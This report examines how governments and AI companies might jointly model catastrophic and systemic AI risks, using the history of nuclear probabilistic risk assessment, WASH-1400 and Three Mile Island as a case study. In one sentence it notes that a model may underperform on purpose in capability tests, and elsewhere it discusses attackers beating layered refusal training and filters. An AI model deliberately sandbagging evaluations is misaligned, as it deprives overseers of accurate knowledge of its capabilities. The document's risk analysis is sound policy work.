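# Joint modelling of catastrophic and systemic risks from advanced AI by governments and companies

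## What a risk model is and why neither side can build one alone

A risk model is a set of causal scenarios leading from a hazard to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe each one is. Nuclear engineers built the first large one in the 1970s, and banks and insurers have since developed their own methods. Risk modelling is still new for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of such systems to assess certain large-scale risks, and the code of practice under the Act asks them for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

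Joint modelling is risk modelling in which government and companies each supply evidence, assumptions or checks that the other lacks. The case for it is that the evidence about AI is divided between them. A developer can test its own model and read its usage records, but it has no informants in terrorist groups and knows little about the weak points in a power grid. A government may have those informants and know those weak points, but still not know what an unreleased model can do.

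### Three questions

The standard definition of risk comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which treats a risk analysis as an answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario s on the analyst's list has a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(s, p, x)}.

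Many people shorten this to probability times consequence, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *Level 3 PRA Project* gives as the traditional definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick thought this product misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death a year both come to one expected death a year, but no government would prepare for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to draw risk as a curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage, adds up their probabilities starting from the worst, and plots the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. Since analysts are also unsure of the curve, a full answer takes a family of curves. Modern reactor assessments account for this uncertainty with a fourth question about how much confidence the other three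 answers deserve.

The list of scenarios is never complete, as critics of the 1975 reactor study stressed. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a final category called "other" and giving it a probability too, using as evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is stronger for a machine with decades of operating history than for an AI system a few months old. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical methods assume analysts can name most failure modes in advance, which does not suit language models because people use them for almost anything.

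Kaplan and Garrick also held that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, people who wished a man in Los Angeles ill put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach inside, while anybody who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. Both judgments are reasonable given the evidence each person had. Kaplan and Garrick quote the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total knowledge must assign the same probabilities. For AI, this is an argument for pooling evidence, since a developer and an intelligence service can each reach a defensible estimate and end up far apart. However, Jaynes was describing an idealised reasoner. Real experts with the same evidence still disagree, so pooling removes only the disagreement that comes from having different evidence.

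### Two pumps

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits risk modelling into scenario building, which maps the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihood and severity to them. Reactor engineers do both with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches as each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of a safeguard and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains that each branching point in the event tree represents a system the plant needs at that moment, and that a fault tree gives the probability that the system fails. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path by the frequency of the initiating event, then add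 up all the paths that end in the same outcome. The whole procedure is called probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA.

Take a plant where some event that calls for emergency cooling happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Two backup pumps stand ready. Either is enough on its own, and each fails with probability 0.01. If the pumps fail independently, the plant loses cooling with a frequency of

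0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year,

or once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, a bad batch of parts or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. The chance of a shared failure is 0.001. Each pump also has a 0.009 chance of failing by itself, so the chance that both do is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. Together these give 0.001081, and the plant now loses cooling about 0.000108 times a year, or once in some 9,250 years. That is about eleven times as often as before, though each pump is as reliable as it was. A third identical pump would make the accident a hundred times rarer if failures were independent, but with the shared cause it lowers the frequency by only about 7 per cent.

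Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that were supposed to fail independently. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Ma and Kvarfordt (2021) describe it as a general conclusion of reactor risk assessments that such failures contribute significantly to the loss of reactor safety systems. A single plant has too few double failures to estimate what fraction of failures share a cause. American analysts use figures from a database that the laboratory and the NRC maintain, which draws on the industry's failure-reporting system and on reports that plant owners file with the regulator.

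The same mistake is easy to make with layered safeguards on AI systems. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then put a separate filter on its answers. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if a prompt that beats the training is no more likely than any other to beat the filter. Unlike pumps, AI safeguards also face attackers who learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first hundred phishing attempts fail will design the next one differently, so a risk model that treats every attempt as independent understates the chance of eventual success.

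### Estimates without records

Analysts can take pump failure rates from maintenance records, but no such records exist for most AI scenarios, so they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. One such procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. Good practice includes training the experts beforehand to match their stated confidence to how often they are right.

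Kaplan and Garrick explained what a probability means by asking the reader to imagine a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. They answered the objection that probability needs data by saying that, when data are short, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". That is fair, but a figure based on guesswork looks the same on paper as one based on fifteen years of pump failures, and Touzet and colleagues warn that readers give numbers more weight than they deserve. One alternative is a qualitative assessment, which Paté-Cornell (2025) notes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* generally ends in adjectives such as "small". Such terms imply less precision, but they can't be multiplied along the branches of an event tree.

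Monte Carlo simulation shows how the experts' uncertainty affects the result. If the analyst knows only that the shared fraction of pump failures is between 1 and 20 per cent, a computer draws a value from that range, calculates the frequency of the accident, and repeats this thousands of times. The answers would range from about once in 50,000 years to once in 4,800, a tenfold spread, even without uncertainty about the pumps themselves. The reliability of this spread depends on the accuracy of the input ranges.

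Deterministic safety analysis leaves out probability. Engineers fix a list of severe events and show that the system survives each one under pessimistic assumptions. A reactor must avoid core damage even if a major coolant pipe breaks and a safety system suffers its worst single failure at the same time. An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. The result is a pass or a fail, and it can miss failures that share a cause. If the rule is that cooling must survive the loss of any one pump, the two-pump plant passes even though a flood could disable both. PRA has the opposite weakness, since an analyst can always argue that the probability of a bad outcome is small.

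Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic approaches, though in very different proportions. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, certifies boats on verifiable evidence and does not accept probabilistic assessments, whereas banks work mostly with probabilities and use stress tests as a backstop. For AI, Touzet and colleagues want deterministic guarantees against the gravest outcomes, whose probability they think must be zero. Deterministic methods cannot guarantee that even for reactors, where they cover only a list of chosen events, and Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. A bigger, practical obstacle is that engineers have no blueprint of an AI system to reason from and no settled list of accidents to test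 against, because developers train these systems on data instead of assembling them from parts whose behaviour they understand.

### Catastrophic and systemic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, but writers and lawmakers set the threshold at very different levels. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A probability of "catastrophe" therefore means little without a stated threshold.

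Systemic risk, in the ordinary sense that comes from finance, is the risk that failure spreads through a whole system, as when one bank's collapse brings down the banks that lent to it. AI could add to this risk without any dramatic malfunction. If a thousand hospitals or trading firms depend on one model, a fault in it could disrupt all of them at once, and their backup arrangements may depend on the same model.

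The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. Article 3 defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model and sell the results. Chin reports that the Act's code of practice lists the types of systemic risk as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A model that helps one group make one pathogen therefore poses what the Act calls a systemic risk and ordinary usage calls a catastrophic one, even if no bank, grid or hospital network fails.

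### Why a test score or a survey is not a risk model

Most of what AI companies publish about dangerous uses of their models is capability test results, such as the share of hard laboratory or hacking problems that a model solves. Touzet and colleagues insist that these scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output. A score counts solved tasks and doesn't give the amount of harm or its probability, which together make up a risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the score describes a hazard. The ocean is also a hazard, and the risk of crossing it depends on whether one goes in a rowboat or a liner.

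A formula that Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025, and that Touzet and colleagues reproduce, sets out the missing steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

In an invented example, tests prove beyond doubt that a model can give expert help with a pathogen, so the first term is 1. If the yearly chance of a serious attempt is 1 in 10, and 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, the risk is 1 in 100 a year. If those chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, a thousand times lower with the same test score. The formula also leaves out uplift, which is how much the system raises a person's chance of success compared with other available tools. If a textbook or a rival's model would have helped as much, the model adds little to the risk. Scores can also understate a model's abilities, because a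 test that most models already pass cannot measure further progress, and a model may underperform on purpose.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 categories of AI risk, over three Delphi rounds in late 2025. Like test scores, the probabilities it reports come without a scenario. For each category, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 categories. "Dangerous capabilities" was highest at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 per cent.

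The beliefs of these serious people are a reasonable first guide to where modelling effort should go. But Saeri and colleagues did not give the experts a common path from cause to harm, and they acknowledge that the experts may have pictured different ones. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both of the top two. Another category, competitive dynamics between developers, got 16.6 per cent, but a race between companies does not kill anyone directly, so a risk model would treat it as a condition that makes other scenarios more likely.

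Nobody can combine the answers into an overall probability either. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but only 10 per cent if they were all the same event under different names. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and warn against inferring one from the results.

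The experts also gave estimates for a world with "pragmatic" safeguards, in which the figure for dangerous capabilities falls to 12 per cent. Saeri and colleagues left the safeguards vague to avoid anchoring people on particular numbers, so nobody can say which safeguard lowered the estimate or which step it blocked. A company deciding whether to release a model, or a ministry with a limited budget, needs to know this.

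### Who holds which evidence

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* divides the analysis of reactor risk into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core suffers damage, and its uncertainties are relatively small because engineers understand the plant's protective systems well. Level 2 covers the release of radioactive material. Level 3 covers health effects and economic losses, and is the least certain because it depends on conditions outside the plant, such as wind, population and evacuation. An AI developer's evidence is likewise best near the start of the chain of events leading to harm, and weaker on who wants to misuse the model and what would stop them, because those depend on the world outside the company.

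The table groups the evidence by the part of a risk model it is needed for. The government column is less detailed because much of the evidence that belongs there is secret.

| Part of the model | What companies know | What governments know | What neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can happen | What their models can do in tests, before release and with safeguards switched off | Which hostile groups and states are active, and by what methods; classified weapons science | Paths to harm that nobody has yet imagined or tried |
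| How likely it is | How often users of their own services attempt misuse, and how often filters catch it | How many capable and willing attackers the intelligence services have found | How many attempts go unseen; how well test results predict success outside the laboratory |
| Whether safeguards fail together | Failure rates of their own filters and monitoring | Known weaknesses in infrastructure, policing and public health defences | How often one cause would defeat company and public safeguards at once |
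| What follows | Which customers depend on a model, and for what | Hospital capacity, emergency plans, links between essential services | The scale of harm from an event without precedent |

This division is only approximate. Government institutes in Britain and the United States now test AI models themselves, and large developers employ their own threat analysts. But each developer sees only how its own services are used, and one that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no usage records at all. Some evidence is held by neither side. Touzet and colleagues note that many organisations whose computer systems are breached keep the data to themselves. Even with complete disclosure, the last column would contain little evidence. Filling it requires experiments, incident records and judgements elicited from experts, and pooling helps mainly by giving those experts more evidence to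 consider.

Governments and companies cannot easily hand all their information to one side, because most company staff lack clearance for classified material, and usage records contain private conversations and trade secrets. A developer that wants to release a product also has a reason to prefer low estimates, and a security agency has reasons to dwell on threats and keep quiet about the weaknesses it exploits.

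Governments and companies can therefore work together to different degrees. With shared data, each side gives the other its evidence and builds its own model. For example, an engineer who takes a failure rate from the database of common-cause failures in reactors still decides alone whether to model the flood. With shared assumptions, the two sides agree on the scenarios and the main inputs, such as the number of groups seeking a pathogen, and then calculate separately. With a checked model, one party builds it and an outside reviewer has enough access to change its inputs and rerun it. Touzet and colleagues outline such an arrangement for AI, in which developers build the model, independent experts audit it, and a regulator compares the result with a risk threshold, the level of risk that requires an agreed action such as withholding a release. With a shared model, government and companies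 maintain one set of scenarios and estimates, and both act on it.

Deeper joint modelling is not always better, because analysts who keep two models of the same hazard can compare them and find what one has left out. If everyone relies on a single shared model, they all miss any scenario it omits, which is another kind of common-cause failure.

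## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) started work on the first full risk model of a nuclear power plant, under the direction of Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before he finished, Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Most people in the field call it by its report number, WASH-1400. Government staff and contractors built the model, and the companies that made and ran reactors contributed little beyond comments on a draft.

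### A death toll without a probability

The AEC wanted the study largely because it had come to regret an earlier one. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory published WASH-740, which estimated the worst harm a reactor accident could do. Congress had asked for an upper limit while drafting a law on liability for nuclear accidents. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a history by the NRC's historian, reports Brookhaven's estimate that 3,400 people could die and property damage could reach $7 billion if a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. Brookhaven had no way to calculate how likely this was. The AEC polled experts, settled on something like one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety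 Study*, some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that such a number could exist.

In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would improve the results. Instead, the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because newer reactors were bigger and held more radioactive material. The AEC then tried to put this in context by estimating the probability of such an accident. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based on judgement and failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year of operation. AEC staff thought both estimates useless, and the commission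 did not publish the update.

Manufacturers' figures were no better. Around 1970 the AEC and the industry were arguing about how often a reactor would fail to shut down when something went wrong. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities". A common-cause failure had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

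Outside pressure forced the AEC to try again. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused, but promised him a new study. The next year a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for the AEC's claim that the worst accidents were too improbable to examine. When he met Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan the work, Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision.

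### Sixty people and two plants

The study took three years and 70 person-years of work, and cost about $4 million. Nearly 60 people took part. About ten were AEC employees, and the rest came from national laboratories, private laboratories and universities. Rasmussen served as a part-time consultant, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran the project from day to day, mostly at the AEC's headquarters. Contractors did much of the specialised work. Aerojet Nuclear Company, for example, collected failure data and helped with the fault trees and event trees, and Brookhaven worked on health effects.

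By the team's own account, reactor manufacturers, engineering firms and electric utilities received the draft in August 1974 and could comment on it, as could environmental groups and critics of nuclear power. The team received about 90 letters in response. It estimated failure rates from many sources of records on similar pumps, pipes and valves, and checked some of them against the nuclear data that existed. The team argued that gaps in these records mattered less than people feared, since an estimate of a very small risk can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful. This was joint modelling only in a limited sense, because the model included industry's equipment and experience, but the government's team chose the scenarios and assumptions and did the calculations.

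The team modelled two plants in detail. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia has a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania has a boiling-water reactor, which lets the water turn to steam in the vessel. The team chose them because they were the largest plants of each type about to start operating, and then applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected the country to have by about 1980. It acknowledged that other plants had different designs, but argued that the extrapolation would overstate the risk. Engineers had begun designing both plants in 1966, before the AEC tightened its safety requirements, so newer plants should be safer. This argument is reasonable for plants on average, but a particular plant from another manufacturer could still have a weakness of its own.

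### From a power cut to a death toll

Rasmussen had planned to use only fault trees. The team soon found that fault trees were poor at describing how an accident unfolds through several interdependent systems, so it added event trees. Wellock considers this combination the study's key innovation.

One example is an accident at Surry that the team labelled TMLB'. It is a station blackout, meaning the plant loses both its outside electricity and its backup supply. A later NRC analysis describes it as one of the plant's more likely accidents.

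The initiating event is a loss of power from the transmission lines, which the team regarded as unplanned but expected. The reactor shuts itself down and the chain reaction stops, but the radioactive fuel still gives off a few per cent of the heat it produced at full power, and this heat declines only slowly. The next branches of the tree therefore cover whether the backup power and the cooling systems work. The team calculated the probabilities for these branches from component failure rates and the likelihood of mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. If every cooling system fails, the remaining water boils away and the fuel heats up until it melts, at about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

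The team did the same for thousands of other paths, including those that begin with a leak, and added up the frequencies of those that end in a melted core. The total was about one core melt per reactor in 20,000 years of operation. For 100 reactors, that is about a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

The consequences of a core melt depend on the containment, the nearly leak-tight building around the reactor. The team expected it to fail eventually. In the more likely case, the molten fuel melts through the concrete floor into the ground, where the soil traps most of the radioactive material. Less often, pressure or flying debris breaks the building open and releases much more into the air. The number of deaths depends on the size of the release, the weather and how many people live downwind. The team calculated 140,000 combinations of these factors, using weather records from reactor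 sites, census data and an evacuation model based on non-nuclear emergencies.

In the most likely outcome of a core melt, nobody outside the plant dies and property damage stays below $1 million. The table gives the study's figures for worse outcomes. These figures cover every type of accident and include only deaths within about a year. The last column shows these figures divided by the core-melt frequency.

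| Early deaths | Chance per reactor per year | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 150 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3,300, the largest number calculated | about 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 50,000 |

The worst case is close to the 3,400 deaths that Brookhaven estimated in 1957, but the Reactor Safety Study also gives its probability. The team estimated that the probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, and the number of deaths by a factor of four. The study's summary gives no separate range for core melt, but the same factor of five would put its probability between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

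These figures all exclude sabotage, because the team found no convincing way to estimate the probability that somebody would attack a plant. Anyone modelling the misuse of AI faces the same difficulty, since the initiating event is usually a person's decision.

### Meteors and car crashes

Far more people read the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with other hazards, than the few who read the main report and its eleven appendices. The summary's graphs indicated that fires, explosions, dam failures, air crashes and similar events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. A table put each American's chance of dying that year at one in 4,000 from a motor accident and one in 5 billion from a reactor accident. According to the summary, an accident killing 1,000 people at one of 100 reactors was as likely as a meteor killing 1,000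 people by hitting an American population centre.

These comparisons had two serious faults. They put death rates from long records, such as those for cars, beside calculated rates for accidents that had never happened. The graphs carried notes on uncertainty, but anyone who remembered only the comparison with meteors would have missed them. The comparisons also counted only early deaths, whereas much of the harm from radiation comes later as cancer. The summary dealt with cancer separately, as a small addition to the normal rate. It estimated that a one-in-a-million accident would cause 170 extra cases a year in a population that would have 17,000 anyway. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, a page by a Canadian anti-nuclear group, lists the study's worst case as 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years in addition to the 3,300 early deaths. According to the summary, the team left cancer off the graphs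 because comparable long-term figures for other hazards did not exist, but a reader of the graphs would still greatly underestimate the toll from a bad accident.

The NRC's press notice for the report repeated the comparisons and called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". Critics disagreed, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). That year Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, held hearings and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC offered a technical review instead.

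### The Lewis panel

The reviewers were seven experts led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They spent a year on the review and took evidence from the NRC, the industry and outside critics. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that the method of combining event trees and fault trees was sound and that the NRC should use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

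The review panel found errors in both directions. The team had often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer and gave no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, both of which would make the risk look too high. But the panel also thought that the team had handled common-cause failures inadequately, and it did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, between the draft and the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Operators managed to shut the reactor down with emergency repairs. The study had not properly weighed either the kind of common cause that disabled many safeguards in this fire or the improvisation that made up for it.

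The panel also called the report "inscrutable". Its members had great difficulty following any one calculation from beginning to end, a problem that had also hampered earlier reviewers. The study team had evaded or never acknowledged good points made by some critics of the draft. Being hard to follow is a serious fault in a model with thousands of inputs, because outsiders need to trace where each number came from to find mistakes or correct them when better data arrive.

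One panel member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, doubting that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. Experience in 1975 was about 200 reactor-years without a melt. Even if the true rate had been as high as one melt per 67 reactor-years, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time, so the claim that the rate was as low as one in 20,000 depended entirely on the model.

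Industry analysts thought the panel too even-handed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on critiques from the utilities' research institute, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. The two sides therefore agreed that the study team had been overconfident, though they disagreed about which way its estimate was wrong. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen also agreed about the uncertainty.

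On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the panel's findings. Hendrie (1979), the agency's chairman, sent Congress a statement in which the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable. The NRC told its staff not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, though staff could still use them to compare designs or requirements. Anyone who requested the study would also receive the panel's report.

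This retreat was narrower than it looked, because the same statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment wherever the data were good enough. But the New York Times reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study, and people inside the NRC seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the agency's blog, quotes Tom Murley, later a senior official, who remembered "a chilling effect on the staff".

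### What Three Mile Island showed

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the secondary cooling system failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work either, because of a maintenance error. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened as designed, but it stuck open and let coolant escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

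Rasmussen's team had warned of this kind of accident. Before 1975 most safety work concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which empties the reactor quickly and lets the pressure fall. The team found that small leaks, operators' mistakes and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk. A small leak needs different equipment, since the pressure stays high and only high-pressure pumps can force water in. Six months before the accident, when the warning had been in print for almost three years, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC gave too little attention to small leaks and human error in both its research and its regulation. The regulator had not yet changed much in response to what experts had learned from the model.

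The study did not foresee the Three Mile Island accident itself. Bartel points out that its analysis of Surry contains no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and switch off pumps they need. Surry's accident sequences are not directly comparable with Three Mile Island's, because Surry's reactor came from Westinghouse and Three Mile Island's came from Babcock & Wilcox, with a different design of steam generator. The study used two plants to represent a hundred, and in this case that choice left out a design difference that mattered.

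Little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island, which fits the study's finding that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. Bartel calls the study prescient on this point, but it deserves only partial credit, because the team expected molten fuel to eventually break through the containment, and in the accident it never left the reactor vessel.

One accident also cannot confirm the core-melt frequency. About 50 plants were running in 1975, so American reactors had built up roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident in March 1979. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was 2 per cent. At one in 4,000, the top of the fivefold range, it was nearly 10 per cent. Either the country was unlucky or the estimate was too low. A partial melt also may not be the event the team had in mind. If anything, the accident supports the panel's view that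 the range should have been wider.

Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, judged the study much more favourably in a lecture 40 years later, saying that the team had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". However, the NRC's later work on severe accidents lists leaking pump seals and dependencies between systems among the problems that analysts had recognised less well in 1975. The Three Mile Island accident revived support for the method. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and research began on fires, earthquakes and human error, the gaps that Lewis and colleagues had identified. The study had also singled out station blackout as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

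### Could the AEC be trusted with it?

The AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and Congress abolished it because of this conflict. Its general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, at first resisted any estimate of consequences, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Ramey added the comparison with other hazards that became the executive summary.

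The commission gave full approval only in May 1973, after Rasmussen had presented a rough estimate that an accident with serious health effects was a one-in-a-million event. He had done little of the fault-tree work by then. That September he told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. Sceptics can cite the early estimate and this testimony as strong evidence that the AEC had settled the answer in advance.

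Yet the 1974 draft raised the estimated chance of a core melt to one in 17,000, nearly 60 times the one in a million that the commissioners had found comforting, and the team published it. The detailed work on fault trees seems to have constrained the analysts more than their sponsor's hopes did. The bias is much easier to see in the executive summary, where the AEC and the team decided which results to show and what to show beside them. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary was really a public statement about reactor safety and should never have been published as a summary of the report.

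An agency with a promotional past could therefore commission useful analysis, but it could not make the public believe the result. Hiring an outside professor was not enough, because he worked with the AEC's staff director, in the AEC's offices and with AEC funding. Moving the study to the NRC in 1975 also did little to help, because the new agency endorsed the summary as warmly as the AEC would have. The Lewis panel did better, although the NRC appointed it too, and Budnitz took a senior post there a month before the panel reported. Its members ranged from a manager at the utilities' research institute to von Hippel, and it printed his dissent. Still, the panel could not establish how wrong the central number was, even with a year to work and the full cooperation of the NRC's staff.

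## Shared nuclear risk models after Three Mile Island

Rasmussen's team had to take many of its failure rates from other industries and used two plants to represent a hundred. In the two decades after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities pooled their equipment records and modelled their own plants, and the NRC built separate models to check the utilities' models. Reactor risk modelling became a joint effort, though the utilities and the NRC argued for years about the numbers and about who could see the data.

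### Confidential reports and pooled failure data

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after President Carter's commission on the accident told them that meeting the regulations was not enough and that they should police their own standards. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, INPO had no legal power and relied on pressure from other utilities to get problems fixed. It evaluated each plant about every 17 months. NRC inspectors had to read these evaluations at the plant, but they could not take copies or base regulatory action on them.

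INPO argued that publicity would make plant staff less candid, and in March 1990 a federal court accepted that the NRC would work less effectively if it could not keep INPO's reports confidential. This left the public with less information. About 12 times in two years, the NRC dropped a planned safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private. One notice concerned a type of relief valve that had caused problems at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had already issued a warning. It found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut one kind of inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. The two bodies still work closely and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*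 (2026) for the international Convention on Nuclear Safety.

INPO's database of equipment failures matters more for risk modelling. All American plants report to it, and it covered more than a million devices, about 140,000 of them key components, according to *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014). Under a contract with the NRC, INPO sends the data to Idaho National Laboratory every quarter. Plants do not write these records for risk analysis, so engineers at the laboratory recode the failures they need, and a second engineer checks each entry. The laboratory may publish industry averages but not reports that identify a plant. NRC staff and INPO's members can consult the detailed records of common-cause failures.

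Pooling records from many plants reveals patterns that one plant's records could not. *Nuclear (Information) Power*, a Union of Concerned Scientists blog post, mocks INPO's secrecy but gives a good example of this. Researchers used ten years of the pooled records to study emergency diesel generators, and found that when one failed to start, the control circuits were usually the cause.

Data on initiating events, such as unplanned shutdowns, come from reports that plants must file by law and that anyone can read. Outsiders can therefore check how often these events happen at American reactors, but they have to trust the laboratory's averages for the reliability of the equipment that responds to them.

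### The industry's own research

In October 1980 the NRC announced that it might require plants to cope with accidents worse than they were designed for. The NRC's 2025 history *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* records that the industry set up the Industry Degraded Core Rulemaking programme, or IDCOR, in direct response. The main dispute was over how much radioactive material would escape after a core melt. IDCOR concluded that earlier studies had greatly overestimated the amount. The NRC's own scientists had already moved some way towards that view, reporting in 1981 that most of the iodine would probably combine with caesium to form a water-soluble compound. This was a significant departure from Rasmussen's assumptions.

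The NRC abandoned the proposed rule in its *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985), which declared that existing plants posed "no undue risk". Separately, NRC chairman Nunzio Palladino put the chance of severe core damage at about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Commissioner James Asselstine dissented, pointing out that estimates for a typical plant ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and that there was no proof that the middle figure was more accurate than either extreme. He put the chance of an accident that exposed people to lethal doses of radiation at between 0.1 and 20 per cent for 100 reactors over the 15 years to 2000.

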